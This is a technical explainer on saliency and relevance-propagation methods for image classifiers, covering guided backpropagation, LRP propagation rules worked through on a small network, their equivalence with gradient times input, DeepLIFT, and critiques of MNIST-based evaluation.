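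A large distance between saliency maps shows only that the maps differ, so it does not support Nie and colleagues' further conclusion that gradient saliency highlights the pixels that matter for a class. The distance was also large in an untrained VGG-16, which had learned no classes, and two maps of unrelated noise are far apart as well.

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues made an adversarial example by altering a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 misclassified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. If those two methods reconstruct the image, their maps should hardly change, since the image was almost the same. The change in the saliency map is harder to interpret, because gradients can fluctuate between similar images even when the network puts them in the same class.

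In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights in the layers up to the start of the last group of convolutions and randomised the weights above. Guided backpropagation still gave almost the same map as in the fully trained network. The layers that combine features into class scores were random, so the map could not have depended on what they had learned. Randomising a single earlier layer had a much larger effect. The picture became blurry when they randomised only the first convolutional layer, and much of the background returned when they randomised only one in the middle.

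### How much the sharpness is worth

The main argument for guided backpropagation was that its maps were sharp. To compare it with deconvolution, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their network after training, so that deconvolution would have switches to use. They also tried a network built with max-pooling from the start, since adding it late might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures in both cases, but they judged this by eye from a few images and did not measure whether the pictures matched what the network used.

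The results from random networks greatly weaken this argument. An untrained network can give a sharp, recognisable picture of a cat, so sharpness cannot show that a map is faithful. A sharp map may even mislead in a way that a noisy saliency map does not, because people who see the outline of a cat tend to assume that the network recognised the cat by its outline.

"Reconstruction" is nevertheless too simple a description of the maps from trained networks. Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with a basic edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from that pixel. The results looked very similar, but guided backpropagation removed some of the background that the edge detector kept. The map therefore contains some information about which parts of the image pass through the convolutional layers. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*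 (2023) uses a variant of the method to show which pixels give positive evidence for features that influence the output.

This also helps explain how deconvolution could do better than gradient saliency on photographs, as it did when Samek and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions with noise. If the evidence for a class usually lies on objects with clear edges, a map that marks those edges will often find important regions and so do well on this test, even if it would mark the same edges for any other class.

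Nie and colleagues analysed maps that start from class scores, so their objection applies less directly to the original use of deconvolution, which starts from a single activation. An activation in a lower layer depends on one filter and a small part of the image, so less averaging over filters hides what is specific to it. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016) gave a "partially negative" answer to whether such methods are useful for visualising individual neurons. They had combined the ReLU rules in a similar way to guided backpropagation and also got crisper pictures with less background.

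Guided backpropagation has remained in use regardless. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) includes it in a review of methods for explaining predictions from brain scans, but repeats an objection from Adebayo and colleagues. In randomisation tests, they found that the method's maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers.

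## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a class score among the pixels of an image. It starts with the score at the output neuron and passes it down one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's amount among the neurons that feed it. The amount that reaches a neuron or pixel is its relevance.

### A set of constraints

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints on how to divide the score, and point out that several algorithms with different results can satisfy them. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the class score:

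```
f(x) = ... = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = ... = Σ_p R_p
```

Here j runs over the neurons of one layer, i over those of the layer below, and p over the pixels.

Layer totals alone would let relevance jump between neurons that have no connection. Bach and colleagues therefore work with messages. The message R_{i←j} is the amount of relevance that neuron j passes down to its input i, and the messages have to meet two conditions:

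```
R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}     (sum over the neurons j that i feeds)
R_j = Σ_i R_{i←j}     (sum over the inputs i of neuron j)
```

The first makes a neuron's relevance equal the sum of the messages it receives, and the second makes it equal the sum of the messages it sends. Together they imply that total relevance is conserved between layers, because adding up the messages by sender or by receiver gives the same total. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, by which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

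These conditions don't guarantee a sensible heat map, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. Let c_i be the contribution of input i, and divide the score in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs:

```
R_i = f(x) · |c_i| / Σ_k |c_k|
```

The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score. For the score x1 − x2 with x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, this rule gives 1.25 to x1 and 0.75 to x2. The input x2 then looks like evidence for the class even though it lowers the score by 3.

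Bach and colleagues also suggest an optional condition that a larger positive contribution to a neuron never gets less relevance than a smaller one. The rule above satisfies this condition too. So whether an LRP heat map is meaningful depends mostly on the rule for computing the messages.

### The basic rule

The simplest rule that takes account of signs passes relevance down in proportion to the contributions. In a linear model the contributions themselves are the natural shares. With an activation function, a neuron's output is no longer the plain sum of what its inputs contribute. Bach and colleagues argue that the contributions are still a sensible guide if the activation function is increasing and maps 0 to 0. They have in mind the ReLU and tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. This gives the basic rule:

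```
R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j     where  z_ij = a_i · w_ij
                                 and    z_j  = Σ_i z_ij + b_j
```

In the small network, with pixels (2, 1) and a score of 5, the calculation is:

```
output:  z = 6 - 1 + 0 = 5,   R = 5
         to h1:   6/5 · 5 =  6
         to h2:  -1/5 · 5 = -1
         to h3:   0/5 · 5 =  0

h1:      z = 2 + 1 = 3,       R = 6
         to x1:   2/3 · 6 =  4
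         to x2:   1/3 · 6 =  2

h2:      z = -2 + 3 = 1,      R = -1
         to x1:  -2/1 · (-1) =  2
         to x2:   3/1 · (-1) = -3

pixels:  x1 = 4 + 2 = 6       x2 = 2 - 3 = -1
```

The hidden relevances are (6, −1, 0) and the pixel relevances are (6, −1), and each set sums to 5. The unit h3 is inactive, so it receives no relevance and passes none on. The unit h2 lowers the class score. The pixel x1 decreases h2's activation, so it receives positive relevance through h2, while x2 increases the activation and receives negative relevance.

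This rule therefore keeps negative evidence, and in a network without biases it conserves the score exactly. If neuron j has a bias, the bias receives a share of the relevance and the messages from the neuron add up to R_j · (1 − b_j/z_j), so the pixel relevances can sum to more or less than the score.

The rule can also produce very large messages when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 10 and −9.99, the denominator is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into messages of 1,000 and −999. They still add up to 1, but they could be large enough to hide everything else in the map.

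### The epsilon rule

Bach and colleagues' first remedy is to add a small positive number, epsilon, to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator so that it always moves away from zero:

```
R_{i←j} = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j      (sign(0) = 1)
```

The drawback is that the stabiliser absorbs some of the relevance. For a neuron with a positive total z_j and no bias, the fraction absorbed is ε/(z_j + ε), so a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it. A bias still absorbs some relevance. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) therefore describes conservation as exact only up to what the stabiliser and the biases absorb.

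With epsilon set to 1, the denominator at the output of the small network rises from 5 to 6, so the hidden units get (5, −0.83, 0). The denominators at h1 and h2 become 4 and 2, and the calculation continues:

```
x1:  5 · 2/4  +  (-0.83) · (-2)/2  =  2.50 + 0.83  =  3.33
x2:  5 · 1/4  +  (-0.83) ·   3 /2  =  1.25 - 1.25  =  0
```

The pixel relevances add up to 3.33, so a third of the score is lost, half of that at the output and half at the hidden layer. The negative relevance of x2 is also gone. A neuron with a small total loses a larger fraction of its relevance, so h2 keeps only half while h1 keeps three quarters. An epsilon of 1 is very large for activations of this size. With an epsilon of 0.01, the pixels get about (5.95, −0.97), close to the result of the basic rule.

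Bach and colleagues left out the stabiliser when they made their MNIST maps because it made relevance leak between layers. They noticed the leak especially when they explained a digit's score for a class other than its own.

### The alpha-beta rule

The other remedy separates the positive contributions to a neuron from the negative ones and normalises each group by its own sum:

```
R_{i←j} = ( α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺  +  β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻ ) · R_j,    α + β = 1
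```

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, z_ij⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and 0 otherwise, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their respective sums. A positive bias is added to z_j⁺ and a negative one to z_j⁻, so biases still absorb relevance. But contributions of opposite sign no longer cancel in a denominator, so both fractions lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of every message.

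Alpha and beta weight the positive and negative contributions. The fraction z_ij⁻/z_j⁻ is positive because both terms are negative, so beta has to be negative for negative contributions to count against what the neuron supports. Bach and colleagues give alpha = beta = 1/2 as an example of the conservation law, but this choice has the same fault as their counterexample, since for x1 − x2 = 5 − 3 it gives both inputs a relevance of 1.

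Many later papers write the rule with a minus sign in front of beta and require alpha − beta = 1. Samek, Montavon and colleagues use that form and recommend alpha = 2 and beta = 1 because this choice gives sharp, nice-looking heat maps for many networks. In the notation used here, these values are alpha = 2 and beta = −1.

With alpha = 1 and beta = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. This is the z-plus rule, which deep Taylor decomposition, a later theory of LRP, also produces. In the small network, the output's only positive contribution comes from h1, so h1 gets the whole score of 5. The rule then splits this score 2 to 1 between the pixels, giving (3.33, 1.67). These values add up to 5 but omit the evidence against the class. Omitting it can also make the maps for different classes look alike.

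The values alpha = 2 and beta = −1 keep negative evidence, but run into trouble at h1. The output has contributions of both signs, so it correctly divides 5 into 10 for h1 and −5 for h2. Both contributions to h1, however, are positive. The alpha part of the rule doubles its relevance, and there is no negative contribution to take the beta part:

```
h1:  to x1:  2 · 2/3 · 10  = 13.33     to x2:  2 · 1/3 · 10  =   6.67
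h2:  to x1: -1 · 1 · (-5)  =  5        to x2:  2 · 1 · (-5)  = -10
pixels:  x1 = 18.33                    x2 = -3.33
```

The pixels now add up to 15, three times the score. According to *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has contributions of both signs, which the literature on the rule assumes without stating. The paper proposes choosing alpha and beta separately for each neuron and using the z-plus rule where negative contributions are missing. Then h1 passes down 6.67 and 3.33, and the pixels get (11.67, −6.67), which adds up to 5.

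| Rule | Relevance of (h1, h2, h3) | Relevance of (x1, x2) | Sum over pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (6, −1, 0) | (6, −1) | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (5, −0.83, 0) | (3.33, 0) | 3.33 |
| z-plus | (5, 0, 0) | (3.33, 1.67) | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | (10, −5, 0) | (18.33, −3.33) | 15 |
| The same, with z-plus at h1 | (10, −5, 0) | (11.67, −6.67) | 5 |

The relevance of x2 is negative, zero or positive depending on the rule. It is hard to call any one of these signs correct, because a small increase in x2 lowers the score, but so does removing x2.

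The basic rule also belongs to the alpha-beta family if alpha and beta can vary by neuron, with weights α_j = z_j⁺/z_j and β_j = z_j⁻/z_j. At the output of the small network, these are 6/5 and −1/5. Small denominators are a problem for the basic rule because they make both weights huge.

Fixed weights avoid that, but they don't depend on how strong the negative evidence is. In the table, h2 has a relevance of −5 even though it lowered the score by only 1. If its weight in the score were −0.001 instead of −1, its relevance would still be about −6. With a weight of exactly 0, it would have no relevance. A sharp map from this rule may therefore exaggerate very weak evidence.

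### Equivalence with gradient times input

The basic rule gives the small network the map (6, −1), the same as gradient times input. For ReLU networks without biases, the two methods always agree. We can prove this by showing that the relevance of every neuron i is

```
R_i = a_i · ∂f/∂a_i
```

This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for every neuron j in some layer, and consider a neuron i in the layer below. An inactive neuron j has a_j = 0, so it has no relevance to pass down, and the ReLU also stops the gradient there. An active one has a_j = z_j. The sum over the active neurons is therefore:

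```
R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j
    = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · a_j · ∂f/∂a_j
    = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · ∂f/∂a_j
    = a_i · ∂f/∂a_i
```

The third line follows because a_j and z_j cancel, and the last line applies the chain rule. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Max-pooling doesn't change the argument, since both methods send everything to the largest activation.

Shrikumar and colleagues derived this result in 2016. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved it by induction later that year in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. Müller had also co-written the original LRP paper. Both derivations also hold for networks with biases, as long as the denominator includes the biases.

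Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to other activation functions by showing that the epsilon rule, with a negligibly small epsilon, always equals the input times a modified gradient. Backpropagation computes this modified gradient using the ratio g(z)/z in place of the derivative of each activation function g. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the derivative, so the rule gives the input times the ordinary gradient. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same conclusion about ReLU networks by a different method.

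For tanh, the ratio of output to input is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 it is 0.48, while the derivative is only 0.07, so LRP passes much more through a nearly saturated neuron than the gradient does. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so near zero the ratio is a poor substitute for a slope. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that on MNIST networks with sigmoid units, the epsilon rule concentrated its values on a few pixels and gave no meaningful map. Bach and colleagues had recommended their rule only for functions that pass through zero, which excludes the sigmoid.

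### Whether LRP avoids gradients

Bach and colleagues described LRP as different from methods based on derivatives, and as a more general principle because it doesn't require differentiable neurons. This is correct as a description of LRP's definition. They trained an older kind of image classifier, whose features came from a discontinuous ranking step, to tell polygons from circles, and applied LRP to it. The resulting map gave positive relevance to the areas around polygons and weakly negative relevance to those around circles.

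The claim is much weaker for ReLU networks, the kind most people wanted to explain in 2015. Any program that computes gradients can produce the same map as the basic rule by multiplying the gradient by the input. This also avoids the numerical instability. A neuron with a small total z_j also has a small relevance, and the two cancel in the proof above, so gradient times input gives the exact answer without a stabiliser, as Shrikumar and colleagues observed.

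Bach and colleagues made their MNIST maps with the basic rule, so the maps for their ReLU networks are gradient times input. These maps could still give relevance to blank parts of the image because Bach and colleagues had rescaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1, so blank pixels were not 0.

Because of this equivalence, the basic rule also shares the strengths and weaknesses of the gradient. If the gradient fluctuates between photographs that look identical, multiplying it by nearly identical pixel values does not remove the fluctuation. Kindermans and colleagues add that the basic rule validly describes what a ReLU network computes for a given image, but implicitly assumes that the data contain no noise or distractors. They tested this by adding noise to MNIST digits and classifying them with a network of 200 hidden units. In a preliminary comparison by eye, the maps from the basic rule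 were crisp without noise, partly because the blank pixels were 0, and got worse as the noise increased.

Implementation invariance is one strength that carries over to the basic rule, but the z-plus rule lacks it. Suppose we add two units to the small network that both compute ReLU(x2), one with weight 1 in the score and the other with weight −1. They always cancel, so the function is unchanged, and the basic rule still gives (6, −1). The z-plus rule counts only the unit with the positive weight, so its map changes from (3.33, 1.67) to (2.86, 2.14).

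So the equivalence covers the basic rule and, nearly, the epsilon rule, but not the alpha-beta rule. This matters when reading comparisons, because a method labelled LRP may use either kind of rule. Ancona and colleagues tested only the epsilon rule. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used gradient times input in place of LRP because they knew of no LRP program that ran on graphics processors. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks*, had released code for Caffe, a neural network library, and for Matlab and Python. Neither Ancona's comparison nor Shrikumar's measures how well the alpha-beta rule works.

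### Where the relevance of a bias goes

The small network has no biases, but most real networks do, and researchers have handled them in several ways. To compare these, we can give h1 a bias of 3, which raises its activation from 3 to 6 and the score from 5 to 11.

| Treatment of the bias | x1 | x2 | Bias | Sum over pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the denominator, with its own share | 6 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
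| Its share split equally between the inputs | 9 | 2 | none | 11 |
| Left out of the denominator | 10 | 1 | none | 11 |

The first row is the basic rule as Bach and colleagues wrote it. They mention that one can redistribute the bias's share to the inputs if necessary. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), which applies LRP to text, splits the bias equally among the inputs. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) leaves biases out of the backward pass so that the relevance adds up to the network's output.

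Both of these restore the sum of 11, but only by assigning the bias's contribution to the pixels. The bias would have added 6 to the score even if the image had been blank. The sign of x2's relevance has also changed, even though raising x2 still lowers the score at the same rate. Full conservation over the pixels may therefore be a less attractive property than it sounds.

Hobson (2022) makes a similar criticism in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. If a neuron is active almost entirely because of a large bias, dividing its relevance among the inputs scales up tiny inputs or weights to account for it. A neuron with a bias of 4.99 and a single contribution of 0.01 would pass all its relevance to that one input. Hobson blames this for the instability that made a stabiliser necessary. This explanation holds for versions of LRP that leave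 the bias out of the denominator, but not for Bach and colleagues' own formula, which includes it.

Hobson proposes two remedies. One is to treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always has the value 1. The network then formally has no biases, so the basic rule conserves the score exactly, and the constant inputs receive the relevance that belongs to the biases. Each bias can have its own constant input, which shows how much that bias mattered, or all the biases can share one input that receives the total. In the example, this remedy gives 6, −1 and 6, as in the first row of the table. Kindermans and colleagues used the same method in their proof.

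The other remedy is to compare the image with a baseline, such as a blank image or the average of the data set, and explain only the difference between their scores. At each activation function, the backward pass uses the slope of the straight line between the neuron's values for the baseline and for the image. Biases cancel because they are the same for both. In the example with the bias, the image scores 6 and a blank baseline scores 1, and the method divides the difference of 5 into (6, −1).

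The two remedies agree here because no unit switches on or off between the baseline and the image. Otherwise they can differ a great deal. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper gives the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), whose output at x = 10.1 is 0.1. The constant-input method assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias, although both relevances are 0 just below x = 10. The comparison with a baseline of 0 assigns 0.1 to x, with no sudden jump. Hobson also notes an unsolved problem with baselines at max-pooling layers, where two ways of writing the maximum using simpler functions lead to different relevances.

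### DeepLIFT

The method with a baseline is essentially DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016 and revised in 2017. They call the baseline a reference input, and require the pixels' contributions to add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the reference. At a linear layer, DeepLIFT multiplies each input's change from the reference by its weight. At an activation function, the main version uses the Rescale rule, which multiplies by the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its total input.

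If a network has no biases, its activation functions map 0 to 0 and the reference is all zeros, then DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule give the same map, as Ancona and colleagues proved. Other references can give different results. In the original small network without biases, take (0, 1) as the reference, which has a score of 0. Only x1 changes, from 0 to 2, and its effect passes through all three hidden units:

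```
h1:  output rises from 1 to 3,  weight  2,  effect on the score  4
h2:  output falls from 3 to 1,  weight -1,  effect on the score  2
h3:  output falls from 1 to 0,  weight  1,  effect on the score -1
total for x1: 5      total for x2: 0
```

The unit h3 is inactive for the image, so the gradient and the basic LRP rule ignore it. DeepLIFT counts it, because switching it off lowered the score by 1. For the same reason, DeepLIFT can handle saturation. In the one-ReLU example from the section on gradients, with a reference of 0, it attributes the whole output to x.

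Integrated gradients gives the same results in these two cases, but needs many gradient computations instead of one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good and much faster approximation to integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply the outputs of neurons together. In those networks, DeepLIFT's contributions may not add up to the change in the score.

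Like integrated gradients, the Rescale rule gives all the credit for min(x1, x2) to the smaller input. To address this, Shrikumar and colleagues introduced a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

The user has to choose the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the average background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. For MNIST, they used an all-zero image because zero is the background value, so blank pixels again get no contribution.

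## What tests on MNIST can and cannot show

When LRP appeared in July 2015, the only numerical evidence for it came from handwritten digits. Bach and colleagues chose MNIST because it has just ten classes, which makes evidence for and against a class easy for people to interpret. For example, a vertical bar is evidence for a 1, and so is the absence of a horizontal bar at the top, because that bar would make the digit a 7. The data are also simple enough for people to compare a heat map with what the network saw in training.

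### A network that learned fixed positions

The first experiments used a small fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. It had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 tanh units and ten outputs, and it classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly. The training digits were all in their usual centred positions, so the network could learn which pixels tend to contain ink in each class.

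Bach and colleagues compared their maps with these ink patterns. For a digit class k, they computed the share of all the training ink at pixel p that belongs to class k:

```
d_k(p) = (ink at p in the training images of class k)
         / (ink at p in all training images)
```

They then gave the network a digit from another class and used LRP to explain its score for class k. The pixels with high relevance were often those where ink is typical of k. For example, the lower part of a 2 had high relevance for both class 2 and class 6. The score for 6 was still negative because the arc at the top of the 2 counted strongly against it.

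The group took this agreement as a sign that the maps were plausible. But this test compares the maps with the training data, and the network may have learned something else. If the network had learned an odd shortcut, a faithful map would not have matched the ink patterns.

They also tried a Taylor expansion on this network. With a blank image as the reference point, the expansion marked the top bar of a 7 as the main evidence for a 7. When they explained the score for class 3 on a picture of a 5, the upper-left stroke counted against class 3. These maps agree with what a person would expect, but the group again checked them only by eye.

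### Blank pixels as evidence

For the other experiments, Bach and colleagues wanted networks that recognise the shape of a digit wherever it appears in the image, so they shifted the training digits by up to four pixels in each direction. They also added 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 units, with either ReLU or tanh activations. They reached 99.2% accuracy after a million training steps and about 97.0% after 10,000.

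The group also coded the background as −1 and ink as 1, so that blank pixels could count as evidence. In the maps of a 4, the blank space at the top was strong evidence for a 4 and against a 9, because a 9 has a stroke there that closes the loop. In the maps of a 3, the middle stroke supported both 3 and 8, while the blank space on the left supported 3 and counted against 8.

The maps looked similar for ReLU and tanh networks. In the ReLU network with less training, the positive and negative areas spread over more of the image, so the maps seem to depend on what the network learned.

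### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues also devised a numerical test called pixel flipping, which changes the pixels of an image in the order that a heat map ranks them and records how the prediction changes. If the map is right, the prediction for the true class should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are flipped first. To flip a pixel, they multiplied its value by −1, which swaps ink and background.

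The test used the ReLU network with 99.2% accuracy and about a thousand test images each of 3s and 4s. Flipping only the blank pixels with high relevance made the prediction for the true class fall fast, and 3s turned into 8s. This is good evidence that the network used the blank space. The prediction also fell sharply when the pixels with the highest relevance were flipped, blank or not, but it fell very slowly when flipping started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero.

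The result also held on average over all ten digits. Changing the highest-scoring pixels first made the prediction for the true class fall fast, and another class eventually overtook it. The prediction fell much more slowly when the pixels with scores near zero were changed first. The group also plotted a random order for comparison with the near-zero order.

Negative relevance was harder to confirm. The group took the relevance map of a 3 for class 8 and flipped the pixels that counted most against an 8. Partway through the flipping, the network classified the image as an 8. The same procedure on a 4 for class 9 produced a noisy blob on top of a stick and raised the prediction for 9 only moderately.

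These results show that the maps separate important pixels from unimportant ones on this network. The group did not flip pixels in the order given by gradient saliency or deconvolution, so the results don't show that LRP is better than the alternatives.

The test also suits the basic rule particularly well. In a linear classifier without a bias, pixel p contributes w_p · x_p to the score, and this contribution is also its relevance. Flipping the pixel changes the score by

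```
w_p · (−x_p) − w_p · x_p = −2 · w_p · x_p = −2 · R_p
```

For a linear model, flipping pixels in order of relevance can be the fastest way to lower the score. A ReLU network behaves like a linear model only while no unit switches on or off, so for a ReLU network this order is only approximately the fastest. Even so, the pixel-flipping test favors relevance values close to those computed by the basic propagation rule.

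In the small network from the first section, with pixels (2, 1), flipping changes the score as follows:

| Order of flipping | Start | After one flip | After both flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| x2, then x1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Flipping x1 first lowers the score more. Gradient saliency and all the LRP rules in the previous section rank x1 above x2, so they would all get the same result. But the LRP rules disagree about whether x2 is evidence for the class, against it or neither, and pixel flipping cannot settle this because it uses only the order of the pixels. In this example, the basic rule gives x2 a relevance of −1, so flipping it should raise the score by 2, but it lowers the score by 3.

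### Pictures and measurements

The 2015 paper covers several other kinds of image, but only as pictures for the reader to judge.

| Images | Classifier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons and circles | Bag of words | Pictures |
| PASCAL VOC 2009 photographs | Bag of words | Pictures |
| MNIST digits | Fully connected networks | Pictures and pixel flipping |
| Photographs of ILSVRC classes | Convolutional network | Pictures |

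PASCAL VOC was an annual challenge in recognising everyday objects such as buses, cats and aeroplanes in photographs. Bach and colleagues classified these photographs with a bag-of-words model, an older kind of model that represents an image by how often various small patterns occur in it. The maps suggested that blue sky helped the model to recognise aeroplanes, and that fur-like textures in wood and plaster could count as evidence for a cat. The group did not test these hypotheses, for instance by changing the colour of the sky.

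For the ILSVRC classes, they ran a pre-trained network from the Caffe software on photographs from Wikimedia Commons, to avoid licensing problems. The map for a rooster marked its comb. The map for a tabby cat marked its fur, but also the road underneath, which had a similar colour and texture. They also showed two pictures of toilet paper with uninformative maps, and noted that the network's scores for that class were low.

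One comparison, using a photograph of a table lamp, came closer to a test. The patterned wallpaper had many strong edges but received little relevance, so the map was not simply marking edges. But this was one of only a few examples, and the group did not count how often strong edges received little relevance.

The MNIST maps used the basic rule, while the maps of ILSVRC photographs used either the epsilon rule, with epsilon at 0.01 or 100, or the alpha-beta rule, with alpha = 2 and beta = −1. The numerical result therefore applies to gradient times input on a fully connected ReLU network. It is not evidence for the alpha-beta rule, which produced some of the photograph maps that readers saw.

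### The argument against relying on MNIST

The usual objection is that success on MNIST doesn't show how a method behaves on complex data. In more detail, it makes three claims:

- The numerical support for the method comes from MNIST.
- MNIST differs from photographs in ways that affect the measurement.
- Nothing else guarantees that the result carries over to photographs.

If all of these are true, the MNIST result gives us little reason to trust the maps on photographs, though they could still be correct there.

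The claim about numerical support is true of the July 2015 paper, but it was no longer true of LRP in general by September, when Samek and colleagues published their comparison on photographs.

Theory does not guarantee a meaningful map either. Conservation is not sufficient, and the equivalence with gradient times input only establishes what the basic rule computes. So the argument depends mostly on whether the special features of MNIST affect the measurement.

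Bach and colleagues partly conceded this. They wrote that using digits has "a mild bias towards our method" because a classifier can learn digits well, which makes its heat maps informative, and because people and algorithms probably recognise digits in more similar ways than they recognise complex scenes. In reply, they pointed to their ILSVRC maps, which they also found plausible. But if people and networks look at scenes differently, a map that seems plausible to a person may not show what the network relied on.

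### How digits affect the measurement

Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white, so flipping a pixel has an obvious meaning, which it lacks in a photograph. The group noted that the replacement for a photograph's pixels would have to suit the subject, since a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur. People also usually subtract an average colour from photographs before giving them to a network. A pixel of exactly that colour then has the value 0, so flipping it by multiplying by −1 leaves it unchanged.

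Coding pixels as −1 and 1 also removes most of the difference between relevance and gradient saliency, because gradient times input then has the same magnitude as the gradient and can differ only in sign. Tests on MNIST coded this way therefore can't show whether multiplying by the pixel value better measures how much each pixel matters.

Pixel flipping is a better test on these digits than it would be on photographs, partly because the network was trained on digits with salt-and-pepper noise. A digit with a few flipped pixels looks much like those training digits, so a fall in the score probably reflects lost evidence. A network that was not trained on damaged photographs may give one a low score simply because it is unlike its training images.

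Blank backgrounds make it easier for flipping pixels in order of relevance to beat other orders. Much of each original image is blank, so a random order wastes many flips near the edges. Pixels with relevance near zero probably lie there too. Ranking pixels by closeness to the centre would likely beat a random order without using any information about the network, so it would have been a useful control.

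One of the main reasons for making heat maps is to find out whether a classifier relies on an object's surroundings. MNIST digits have empty backgrounds, so even a perfect result on MNIST would not show that the method can detect this.

The number of classes affects how well people can check the result, though it matters less for the flipping test itself. Bach and colleagues could show maps of a digit for all ten classes, and a reader can see why a 3 with extra strokes on the left becomes an 8. With the ILSVRC classes, few people could say what the evidence against a particular breed of terrier should look like.

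Depth is a more serious problem for the basic rule, because any noise in the gradient carries over into its maps. Balduzzi and colleagues' formula for untrained networks gives a correlation between the gradients for two inputs of 1/8 after three layers and about 1/65,000 after 16. These numbers don't apply directly to trained networks, but a clean map from three layers is still weak evidence that the rule will work on a much deeper network.

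The MNIST networks also had no convolutions. Guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image, but this tendency is much weaker in fully connected networks, so a test on the MNIST networks could miss it.

The agreement between people and networks is probably the most important difference. If both recognise a digit by the same strokes, a map that matches human expectations will also be faithful, and a test can't distinguish the two properties. This agreement isn't guaranteed even on MNIST. The first network could rely on where ink usually appears, and the group shifted the digits in the later experiments to make the networks use shape. That choice may partly explain the maps' success.

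### Adding a grey background

Ten years later, researchers working on LRP were still using versions of MNIST. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, placed the digits in 50-by-50-pixel images with an uneven grey background. They trained a fully connected network with layers of 256, 128 and 10 neurons that was 91% accurate on held-out images. They applied the basic LRP rule and displayed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the pixels for one digit. They judged the selected pixels to be not very relevant.

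This only weakly supports the objection that empty backgrounds make MNIST too easy. The network was also less accurate than the 2015 networks, and Bach and colleagues had warned that poor classifiers produce less informative maps. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the background from that of the lower accuracy.

Nyiri and Gibaru blame small denominators. Their formula for the basic rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, so a neuron with a large bias can have a high output and a tiny denominator, which makes its messages huge. In the version by Bach and colleagues, which includes the bias, small denominators cancel out in a ReLU network, so any noise in the map comes from the gradient and not from the division.

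They also tried the basic rule on two photographs with the much deeper VGG-16 and, again judging by eye, called the results "quite disappointing". This fits the concern about depth and the fact that the 2015 maps of photographs used other rules.

Their alternative, Relative LRP, replaces the division by a neuron's total with a division by its number of inputs, M_j. In a fully connected network the rule is:

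```
R_i = Σ_j  a_i · w_ij · R_j / M_j
```

This rule avoids small denominators and has no settings such as epsilon to adjust. However, the relevances no longer add up to the score, and Nyiri and Gibaru claim conservation only up to a multiplicative factor. In the small network, the rule gives the hidden units (10, −1.67, 0) and the pixels (11.67, 2.5). The basic rule gives the pixels (6, −1), so rescaling cannot turn one map into the other. The relevance of x2 changes sign because h1 has a larger total than h2 and so gets more weight without the division.

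Nyiri and Gibaru tested their method on digits with grey backgrounds and also compared it with others on VGG-16, VGG-19 and the residual network ResNet-50. An LRP tutorial from TU Berlin (2019) also covers both a simple ReLU network for MNIST and VGG-16. Digits are a reasonable place to start if tests on photographs follow.

### The same network with a different zero

A simple data set can be useful for finding faults in explanation methods, because researchers can control the network and check each step. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two MNIST networks that give the same outputs for corresponding images. Several methods still produced different heat maps for the two networks.

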